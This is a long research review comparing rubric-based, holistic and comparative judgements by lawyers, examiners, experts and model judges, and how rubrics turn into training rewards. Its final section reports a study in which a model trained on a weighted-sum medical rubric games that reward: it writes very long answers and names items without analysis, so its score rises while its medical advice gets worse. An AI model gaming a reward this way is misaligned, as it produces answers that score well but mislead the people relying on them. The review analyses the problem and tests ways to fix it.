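The 2.8-point difference between the 57.0% and the rubric's 54.2% doesn't reliably measure the advantage of comparisons, because the rubric figure has no correction for length. It comes from the original documents, where extra words could have earned points by covering more criteria or lost them by introducing more errors. Nobody scored the long rewrites with the rubrics, so there is no length-balanced rubric rate. The two figures also come from different samples. Every pair in the length test included an excellent document and only 12 lawyers took part, while the rubric figure covers all three levels and all the lawyers who used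 rubrics.

### Why the rubrics did worse

One explanation is that these rubrics measured the differences between the documents poorly. Yang and colleagues compared the points lawyers gave to documents of different quality levels on each positive criterion. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. When an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent document received more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. A criterion such as "identifies the change-of-control clause" would produce a tie if all three documents mention the clause, even if only one explains what it would cost the client.

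The researchers also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Of these, 67 concerned one of the six qualities that the model had varied, but most of those were about completeness. The rubrics may therefore have included few criteria on depth, nuance or willingness to take a position. That would be omission loss, which a better rubric could reduce.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) provides some further evidence that the criteria were at fault. It drops criteria on which several model judges disagree, without using any human scores. On JudgmentBench, this raised the judges' agreement with the lawyers' scores from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743, so some of the criteria seem to have been hard to apply consistently. But this doesn't show that the remaining criteria would rank the documents better. Criteria about nuance may be among the hardest to score, and dropping them would make the rubric more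 consistent but less complete.

When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, part of the problem was aggregation loss, caused by the aggregation rule. GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the intended order. It also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, which left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, its scores ranked excellent documents above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores made much less difference, raising the same figure from 57% to 63%.

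A second explanation is that experts find it easier to say which of two documents is better than to score one by itself. The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this argument for comparisons in 1927. It fits the findings that comparisons took less time and that lawyers at every level of experience did better with them.

JudgmentBench gives little support to a final explanation, which is that the rubrics missed tacit qualities that lawyers recognise but can't list, as Sadler would expect. The researchers described the six qualities in words when they instructed the model, so somebody could have written criteria for them. If tacit expertise were the main reason, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from comparisons, but they gained the least. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years' experience had win rates of 74.3% with comparisons and 55.5% with rubrics, while those with 20 years or more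 had 55.7% and 50.6%. However, the most experienced group had only seven lawyers, and they may have disagreed with the instructions about what makes a legal document excellent.

A direct test would be to have lawyers score the published documents directly on the six qualities instead of using the supplied rubrics. If those scores recovered the intended order as well as comparisons do, the rubrics would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the difficulty of scoring documents one at a time would be a better explanation.

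Yang and colleagues checked whether the result depends on all six qualities varying together, which they seldom do in real documents. They generated documents that were strong in some qualities and weaker in others, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparisons had a win rate of 58% and rubrics 45%, a difference about as large as before. No lawyers judged these documents.

### Comparisons and marks for exam essays

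Education researchers have studied the second explanation for longer, mostly with school essays. They usually collect many comparisons from several judges and combine them with a statistical model. The resulting scores tend to be reliable, meaning that they vary mostly because the essays differ, not because of errors in judging. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten comparisons for each piece of work are generally enough. It recommends aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

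High reliability might come from comparing or from having many judges. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without using a scoring guide or comparing essays in pairs. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated the two effects. They used 150 essays from the English language exam that students in England take at about 16. In one earlier study, 17 examiners had each given every essay a mark out of 40. In another, different examiners had compared random pairs of the same essays, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. Benton and Gallacher used the marks to rebuild the comparisons. For each pair that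 a judge had compared, they took the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given both essays and recorded the essay with the higher mark as the winner. They then fitted the same kind of statistical model to the real and the rebuilt comparisons and checked how well the resulting scores predicted the students' other results in English.

| Source of the essay scores | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English literature | Examiner minutes per essay |
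|---|---|---|---|
| One examiner's mark | 0.48 | 0.54 | 7 |
| Average of two examiners' marks | 0.56 | 0.62 | 14 |
| Real comparisons | 0.57 | 0.61 | 23.5 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 0.56 | 0.65 | 94 |

Comparisons predicted the other results better than one examiner's mark did. *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (Steedle and Ferrara, 2016) found an advantage of similar size. But the rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so seeing the essays side by side doesn't seem to have improved the examiners' judgment. The advantage came from using more judgments and from a model that removes differences in severity between examiners. Two examiners' marks did about as well as the comparisons and took less time, although the marking time of seven minutes per essay is a rough estimate from a questionnaire.

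The statistical model may matter less than the number of judges. In *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, Jones (2025) reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of modelled ones. The raw scores were less reliable or less valid in only about a fifth of cases.

Benton and Gallacher's result helps to interpret JudgmentBench. Having many judges can explain the very high rank correlation for the lawyers' comparisons, but not the difference in win rates, because win rates count each lawyer's judgments separately. The rubric win rate also resembles comparisons rebuilt from marks, since it depends on which of two documents the same lawyer gave the higher total. The rebuilt comparisons matched the real ones for exam essays but did much worse for legal documents. If comparing were easier in general, the real comparisons should have done better in both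 studies, so the legal rubrics and the lengths of the documents are more likely causes. In the essay study, length affected marks and comparisons about equally, and very long essays did no better than average ones. However, the two studies used different standards of quality, and legal documents may be harder to mark than essays.

Some comparison software chooses each new pair according to earlier results, usually to match essays of similar quality. For the same 150 essays, this method had a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs, but its scores predicted the students' other results less well. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the reliability formula gives inflated values when software selects pairs this way.

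### A quicker rubric with more markers

If the benefit comes from having several judges, a simpler rubric might achieve it with less work. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested this with 15 experienced examiners and 450 essays from a later version of the same exam. Under the normal mark scheme, examiners choose a level for each of two criteria and then an exact mark within that level. In the simplified version, they chose only the levels, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. For the comparisons, examiners were told to trust their instincts and not to re-mark the essays.

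Marking an essay took about 8.9 minutes with the full scheme and 3.1 with the simplified one, and comparing a pair took 3.7. Three examiners could therefore each mark the same 1,000 essays with the simplified scheme in a combined 157 hours, about as long as one examiner would need with the full scheme (149 hours). The average of their three marks had a correlation of 0.71 with the students' marks on a similar essay, while a single examiner's marks with the full scheme had correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. After ten judgments per essay, the correlation for comparisons was also 0.71, but that many comparisons would take 304 hours. After four judgments per essay, which would take 122 hours, the correlation was 0.61.

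So when examiner time is limited, a short rubric used by several people may be a better choice than comparisons, but the evidence is only suggestive. Each method was tested on a different set of 150 essays, and the differences in correlation between the new methods were not statistically significant. The full scheme's marks also came from the real exam, where examiners were under more pressure than in a study.

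Walland and Benton also had examiners rank packs of ten essays. Ranking a pack took about 31 minutes. The correlation with the other essay never rose above 0.64, even after each essay had appeared in seven or eight packs, although the reliability of the rankings was 0.92. Consistent rankings are evidently not always better predictions, but the essays in this group also had the lowest correlation under the normal scheme.

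Nagl points out that German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. A position in a ranking doesn't give them a specific reason to dispute. Nagl argues that rubrics should remain the default for legal exams because they are the easiest to audit.

### Whether to judge the whole before the parts

In *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011), experienced teachers scored 257 pieces of writing by US students aged roughly 11 to 14. The scores ran from 1 to 6, overall and on six criteria: ideas, organisation, voice, sentence fluency, word choice and conventions such as spelling. One group gave the overall score before the sub-scores and another gave it after them. Three months later, a third group gave only overall scores and a fourth gave only sub-scores.

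| What the teachers did | Average overall score | Average of the six sub-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score first | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Sub-scores first | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| Only one kind of score | 2.79 | 2.81 |

When teachers gave the overall score first, it was almost the same on average as the scores from teachers who gave only an overall score. When they gave it after the sub-scores, it was about 0.2 points higher. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that the overall score should come first. They suggest that teachers who go through the criteria look for evidence of achievement each time, find more of it, and become more generous. Scores for conventions barely changed, which they attribute to conventions being scored mostly by finding errors.

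The sub-scores in the table don't fit this explanation well. Teachers who started with the sub-scores averaged 3.11, while teachers who gave only sub-scores averaged 2.81. Neither group had yet given the piece an overall score, so the order of scoring can't easily explain why one was more generous. Only six teachers started with the sub-scores, and they may just have been lenient. The statistical tests treated the 257 pieces of writing as the sample, so they couldn't separate an effect of order from the habits of those six teachers.

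The averages also don't show whether the order of scoring changed the ranking. If every overall score rose by 0.2, no information about which pieces were better would be lost. It would be more worrying if an overall score given last only summed up the sub-scores, because the sub-scores would then predict it well no matter what the rubric had left out. Eight teachers thought aloud as they scored, and in one transcript, two pages of reasoning about the criteria led to a single sentence about the overall score.

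When experts give the overall score first, it may influence their sub-scores. One teacher who scored in that order reported second-guessing scores to make the two kinds match, even while knowing they didn't have to. JudgmentBench avoided influence in either direction because no lawyer used both methods on the same task. But this means its data can't show how well a lawyer's own sub-scores would have predicted that lawyer's choices.

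## Studies where combined sub-scores beat the expert's overall judgment

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since at least the 1940s, usually on questions whose outcome later became known, such as whether a student did well or a patient survived. Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in 1954 and found that formulas generally predicted better. In a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that no more than 5% of 136 such studies favoured the expert. Most of this research is about people's futures and very little is about the quality of documents, but it is still the best evidence that an expert's sub-scores can be more useful than the expert's overall verdict.

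### Biopsies and survival

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study is the one most like rubric scoring. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that doctors could not treat at the time. They scored each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, and also rated the overall severity. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare both kinds of score with how long each patient lived.

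The overall ratings had correlations with survival time that were all close to zero, and some were in the wrong direction, according to Dawes (1979) in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A weighted sum of the sub-scores did predict survival. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe the relationship as modest but significant.

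The same pathologists gave both kinds of score after looking at the same slides. They had an advantage when they rated overall severity because they could use anything they saw, while the formula used only nine sub-scores. The sub-scores contained information about survival that the pathologists lost when they combined the features themselves.

The comparison somewhat favored the formula, though. Einhorn derived its weights from actual survival times, while the pathologists were rating severity, which isn't quite the same as predicting how long a patient will live. A fairer comparison would use a formula whose weights don't come from outcomes.

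### Formulas with crude weights

Dawes tested such formulas on five sets of predictions. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to predict whether 861 patients would be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. In two others, students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten facts about each. In the fourth, an admissions committee rated applicants, and Dawes compared its ratings with those of professors who later taught them. In the last, people estimated the values of ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated from size, shape and greyness.

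The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcomes. The second column of figures comes from formulas that imitate the judges, with weights fitted to each judge's predictions. For the third, Dawes and a colleague drew weights at random 10,000 times and fixed only their direction, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Imitation of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
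|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and only 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights. The committee's figure is the least certain because Dawes could base it on only 23 students.

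Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per variable to outperform equal ones. By that standard, a rubric with 11 criteria would need 165 to 220 graded responses to the same task.

Dawes's findings don't mean that rubric writers can ignore weights. Dawes first put all the variables on a common scale, and researchers had already chosen variables they had reason to think mattered. Equal weights fail when a rubric lists trivial criteria next to essential ones, as in the capital-of-France example. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and at scoring it, but bad at combining the scores.

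### Why a formula can beat the judge it imitates

The weights for the imitations in the table came entirely from the judges' predictions, yet the imitations predicted the outcomes better than the judges did. This was true for 26 of the 29 psychologists.

The usual explanation is that judges are inconsistent. A member of an admissions committee might give grades a lot of weight for one applicant and very little for the next, because they are tired or the previous file was unusually good. A formula that imitates the judge applies the judge's average weights to every applicant.

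The lens model, a theory of judgment from the 1950s, expresses this as an equation. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, explain its four quantities. R_e is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the available information. R_s is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that imitates them. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums miss, so it is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual weights in the right direction. Then

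judge's accuracy = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²),

while the imitation's accuracy is G·R_e. Suppose R_e is 0.6, R_s is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is zero. The judge's predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the outcome, and the imitation's have 0.54. To catch up, the judge would need a C of about 0.28. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of lens model studies in which C was typically zero or very small.

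A judge's departures from the formula include random error and any response to interactions or to things that aren't on the list. According to Dawes and colleagues, even the departures a judge would repeat are unrelated to accuracy. Omission loss can therefore involve a real part of an expert's thinking that doesn't help predict the outcome.

Random weights did better than the imitations in three of the five studies, so consistency is probably not the whole explanation. The judges' weights seem to have contained little useful knowledge beyond whether each variable should count positively or negatively.

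One study seemed to favor the experts until its inputs were rescaled. Forty-three loan officers used five financial ratios to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their imitations 72%. The accuracy of a single ratio, assets to liabilities, was 80%. When another researcher rescaled the ratios, some of which had very skewed distributions, 72% of the imitations beat the officers they were based on. As with the reasoning and communication scores that had to be turned into logarithms, whether adding the inputs worked depended on their scale.

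### Why adding works when criteria interact

In the ellipse experiment, the true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the values for size, shape and greyness. Every term in this formula is an interaction, yet the sum of i, j and k had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that i, j and k are independent scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, so each has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. Write them as 3 + a, 3 + b and 3 + c. The value becomes

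27 + 6(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ca).

The middle term is a plain sum with a variance of 216. The last term, the only part a sum leaves out, has a variance of 12. The sum therefore explains 216/228, or 95%, of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.97.

The sum works because raising any score raises the value, though by an amount that depends on the other scores. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone. If the scores ran from −2 to 2 instead, the value would be just ab + bc + ca. Raising a would then help when b + c is positive and hurt when it is negative, and a sum would explain none of the variation in the value, as with the wine and the main course.

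A rubric writer who wants to add up sub-scores should therefore worry most about criteria that improve some work and make other work worse. Figures add little to a grocery memo without a recommendation, but they don't make it worse. A confident tone, however, may improve a memo with sound analysis and make one with bad analysis more dangerous. A sum is exactly right only under much stricter conditions, but the formulas in most of these studies didn't have to be exact to beat a judge.

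Wrong weights also do little damage to a sum of sub-scores, especially when the criteria are positively correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. The two totals correlate at 0.93 if X and Y correlate at 0.5, but only at 0.50 if X and Y correlate at −0.5. In the studies that Dawes and colleagues reviewed, the variables were often positively correlated, because talent and effort raise both test scores and grades. Among admitted applicants, the correlation can become negative, because someone with poor grades needed another strength to get in. The same could happen when a developer compares only a strong model's best responses, so weights may matter most there.

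A simple formula may not be good enough even when there is a correct answer. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began Pathfinder, a computer system for pathologists, in 1983. It had to choose among more than 60 lymph node diseases using over 100 visible features. A feature may be evidence for one disease and against another, so there is no single scale on which more is better. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compares a version that wrongly treated the features as conditionally independent with one that represented how they depend on each other. The second version was worth the extra cost of building it.

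### Hiring and university admissions

Kuncel and colleagues combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted how people would do at work or in education. They only included studies where the experts had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often the experts had more. Some formulas used equal weights and others used weights fitted to the sample. Fitting makes a formula look more accurate than it would be on new applicants, so the table gives two corrected correlations for the formulas. The stricter one estimates how well the fitted weights would work on a new sample.

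| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, stricter correction | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and potential for it | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formulas explained about 19% of the variation and the experts 8%. The formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes under the stricter correction, but it never reversed. Some individual studies favoured the experts. In one with 38 graduate students, professors' predictions correlated at 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula's.

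Much of the information in these studies came from tests and records, though some studies also used ratings from interviews and exercises. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence for combining information by formula than for having experts produce sub-scores.

Some sub-scores aren't worth combining. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, in which interviewers rated each prisoner's prognosis under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year, and none of the ratings predicted who would (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The interviewers' sub-scores were forecasts, and a rubric criterion such as "the board could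 act on this" is closer to those than to the features Einhorn's pathologists scored, which they could see on a slide. "Gives earnings at the end of year five" is closer to the pathologists' features.

### Agreement about scientific presentations

The US National Institutes of Health once refused to replace overall ratings of grant proposals with ratings on separate criteria, on the grounds that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) compared them on talks at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria.

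In four of six sessions, raters agreed more closely when they used separate criteria, and three of those differences were statistically significant. The difference across all six sessions combined was also significant. A second experiment with posters found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

This study didn't compare the ratings with any outcome, so it shows only that the separate ratings were more consistent. Averaging alone should improve consistency somewhat. If a rater's errors on five criteria are unrelated and equally large, averaging the ratings cuts the variance of the error to a fifth. The raters may therefore have judged each talk no more perceptively than before. Greater agreement is still useful to a committee that has to defend its decisions, or to a developer who can afford only one rater per response.

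### What the overall judgment can still add

An expert's overall verdict can contain useful information even when a formula beats it. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) used a large database of structured interviews, in which interviewers rated candidates on several dimensions and made a global judgment. A formula combining the ratings predicted the outcome better than the global judgment did, but using both was more accurate than using either alone. The interviewers must have noticed something that their ratings didn't record.

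Doctors have also beaten formulas in a few medical studies, often when they had seen the patients and the formula used only a few measurements. In one study, a specialist who had examined patients in intensive care predicted their outcomes better than a standard scoring system. Dawes and colleagues note that a later version of the system predicted survival in hospital better than doctors did. They recommend adding whatever the expert noticed, including an overall impression, to the formula as another variable and setting its weight from the data.

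Letting the expert adjust the formula's answer seems to work less well. In one experiment, people tried to pick which baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them that choosing the player from the higher-placed team would be right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often, and neither group was right as often as the rule. Dawes and colleagues caution that only a few experiments have tested this.

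Dawes also looked for good applicants whom a formula would miss. The psychology department at Oregon had decided to reject applicants below a certain score without reading their files. Dawes secretly passed along to the committee any applicants below the cutoff who had some special strength. The other members didn't notice. They rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for every low scorer with a special strength there was a higher scorer with a comparable one. Sadler recommends a similar search for outstanding essays that a rubric would mark down.

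### Predicting an outcome and reproducing a judgment

Einhorn could show that the pathologists' overall ratings were wrong because the patients' survival times were recorded. When developers collect preferences, the expert's opinion is often what they are trying to predict. In those cases, if the combined sub-scores are higher for memo B but the expert prefers memo A, the formula is wrong by definition. A formula that predicts bankruptcies better than experts do may still be poor at predicting the experts' opinions.

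Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, came closer to this situation. Participants saw four characteristics of each college. They rated the college as a whole, rated each characteristic separately, and compared colleges in pairs. The combined separate ratings matched the order from a participant's own comparisons better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. Since everyone saw the same four characteristics, there was little room for the separate ratings to leave out something that mattered, which is a bigger danger with a long memo.

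The result for 10 colleges may seem odd, since both the overall ratings and the comparisons are holistic judgments. But a single overall rating is also a noisy measure of what a person thinks. The share of its variation that it has in common with the expert's stable opinion is its repeatability. For a formula, that share is R² divided by the repeatability, provided that the same random errors don't affect the sub-scores. The formula is therefore closer to the expert's stable opinion than the expert's own overall score if

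R² > repeatability².

In the invented example of 200 grocery memos, repeatability was 0.80, so the threshold was 0.64. The formula with interactions had an R² of 0.56, which was below the threshold, so the expert's overall score was the better measure. If repeatability had been 0.70, the threshold would have been 0.49 and the formula would have been better. Averaging two or three overall scores from the same expert would raise the threshold again.

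Several of the "outcomes" in this research were also judgments. The Oregon students' later success was measured by averaging professors' ratings, with five or six professors per student on average, and much of the evidence on job performance came from supervisors' ratings. In those cases, the formula was better than one expert at predicting what other people would think after knowing the person for longer. Developers could run the same test on memos by having a panel of executives study each one at length, then checking whether another expert's sub-scores or overall score better predicts the panel's average verdict. Averaging would reduce the panel members' individual errors, but not any bias they share.

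When the correct diagnosis eventually becomes known, developers can test sub-scores and overall verdicts against it and use whichever combination predicts it best. If an expert strongly feels that the formula is wrong, that is a reason to add a variable and test again. Outside standards are rarer for professional writing, and comparisons did better than rubrics against the one in JudgmentBench.

Dawes would add up sub-scores even where there is no outcome to measure. His example is a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers identified three considerations: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers advising them weighted the three equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all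 of them. The city council accepted it. The method worked because everyone could agree which direction was better on each consideration, and because the experts were scoring physical effects.

Stories have neither advantage. An ambiguous ending can make one story and ruin another, so the criteria may not be conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher score on one may help or hurt depending on the others. No later event shows which editor was right about a story's quality, since sales and prizes measure other things. A sum of sub-scores might well be more consistent than an editor's verdicts, but the biopsy and hiring studies can't show that it would judge quality more consistently. The best available target for a formula is probably the editor's own verdict, repeated after a gap or pooled with other editors' verdicts. A formula should replace the editor's judgment only if it predicts those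 repeated or pooled verdicts better than a single reading does.

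## Model judges and reward training with separate checks or one overall score

Once training starts, a model judge does most of the scoring. Developers can tell it to check items one by one or to give a single verdict. Researchers can compare the two methods on the same judge and the same responses by changing only the instructions. They can't do this with experts, who remember what they have read. Huynh and colleagues made this comparison with model judges and found that the judges' overall scores were usually closer to people's overall scores than the judges' separate checks were. Later experiments varied what the judge splits up and how its checks are turned into a reward.

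### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judge had to say whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four sets of instructions:

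- split the candidate into single claims and check each one against the reference;
- give an overall verdict, guided by a short rubric that mentions correctness and completeness, without splitting anything;
- split the reference into claims and check whether the candidate covers each one;
- split both.

Three data sets each supplied 200 questions with two candidates per question, or 400 rows per data set. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, and QAMPARI has questions with long lists of answers. For these two, the other candidate contained only the first half of the answers. The table shows how often the judges chose the right label on ASQA.

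| Instructions | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% |
| Overall verdict | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | – |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | – |

The judges were most accurate when they split the reference, scoring 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points higher than with an overall verdict. They were least accurate when they split the candidate, scoring 7.25 to 15.5 points lower than with an overall verdict. The differences are larger on the incomplete answers alone, because the judges accepted nearly all the exact copies. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, 46.5% when it gave an overall verdict and 87% when it split the reference.

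A list of the candidate's claims has no entry for anything the candidate leaves out. A judge that checked only the figures in memo B on the grocery chain could find them all correct and miss that the memo has no recommendation. Zhang's first set of instructions also didn't mention completeness, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. On a sample of 50 rows, Opus 4.6 was right only 78% of the time even when the instructions for splitting the candidate asked for completeness, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the overall verdict.

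On QAMPARI, the overall verdict and splitting the reference were both over 99% accurate, and splitting the candidate was 1.75 to 7 points less accurate than the overall verdict. But on TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than the overall verdict for all four judges, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. TruthfulQA's wrong answers contradict the reference, so a judge can catch them by checking their claims.

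The ranking also depends on what the label means. Zhang relabelled 60 rows from the three data sets and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered fully supported. One of these answers gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment but omitted its passage through Congress, which the reference also covered. Splitting the reference did best and splitting the candidate did worst with the original labels, but the order reversed for every judge with Zhang's labels. Splitting the candidate then got 54 or 55 rows correct, the overall verdict 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. The differences are only a few rows, and only one person labelled them, but they show how a small change in the standard can reverse the ranking.

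A rubric based on a good answer works much like splitting a reference answer into parts, so it should catch omissions well. But it may also penalise a response for lacking something the reference happened to include. Zhang's experiment doesn't test the weighted sum, because the judge chose the final label itself under all four sets of instructions.

### When a checklist helps the judge

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six kinds of checklist and gave them to eight model judges. When the judges compared 885 pairs of responses, six of the eight did worst with no checklist. But when they scored 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5, half of the judges agreed least with the experts while using a basic checklist.

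The researchers also tested using a checklist only on cases where a judge's ten attempts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist when judges compared pairs of responses, and in none when they gave scores. Disagreement among the experts may have limited what a checklist could achieve on InFoBench, since their scores correlated at only 0.353 on its easier half.

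The choice of criteria matters too. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) kept only criteria on which the response people preferred usually scored higher. This raised judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. They give length as an example of a poor criterion, because many pairs of responses differ in length but people prefer the longer one only about half the time. Like a confident tone, length may improve some responses and spoil others, so it is a bad criterion to include in a total score.

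### Adding up the checks or scoring the list as a whole

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of computing a reward from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the reward is a weighted sum of separate checks. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric, including importance labels, and gives one score. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and on multiple-choice science questions.

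Implicit aggregation did best overall. Compared with training on an overall score given without a rubric, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes "brittle". HealthBench adds up points for separate criteria, so it didn't obviously favour a model trained on overall scores.

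Implicit aggregation helps because the judge gets more information before making an overall judgment. In a further experiment on HealthBench, the researchers varied that information.

| What the judge saw besides the response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
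| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained with the best rubric, and turning the reference into a list added the other 4.2. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the criteria didn't lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the formula by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. After a small model was trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'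 criteria for that case.

Scoring the same list as a whole recovered nearly 40% of the 28-point loss. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group recovered about a third. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so length alone wasn't the problem.

The researchers attribute the damage to how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of telling the parent to go to hospital and a 50% chance of including a reminder about fluids. If the reward is a sum in which each criterion has a weight of 0.5, raising either chance by 40 percentage points adds 0.2 to the expected reward. The model will probably learn the fluids reminder first, because it is easier. If the answer instead earns credit only when it meets both criteria, and the two are independent, the expected reward starts at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The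 same 40-point improvement raises it to 0.18 for the fluids reminder and to 0.30 for the hospital advice. In general, when a group of criteria must all be met, the gain from improving one is the size of the improvement multiplied by the group's weight and by the chance that the answer meets all the others.

Edits to the untrained model's answers in 300 clinical cases showed the same incentive. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Naming an item no longer raised the score when the criteria were grouped.

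A model scored the answers against the physicians' criteria, so these numbers aren't expert verdicts. Two model judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. But in creative and other writing, both judges preferred the model trained on the weighted sum at least 98% of the time. This is surprising if, as Zou and Xu argue, splitting a judgment does the most harm in creative work. However, model judges may miss what an editor would notice. Better formulas recovered only part of the loss on medical answers. The full method, which rewrites each group of criteria and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, far below the untrained model's 54.1.

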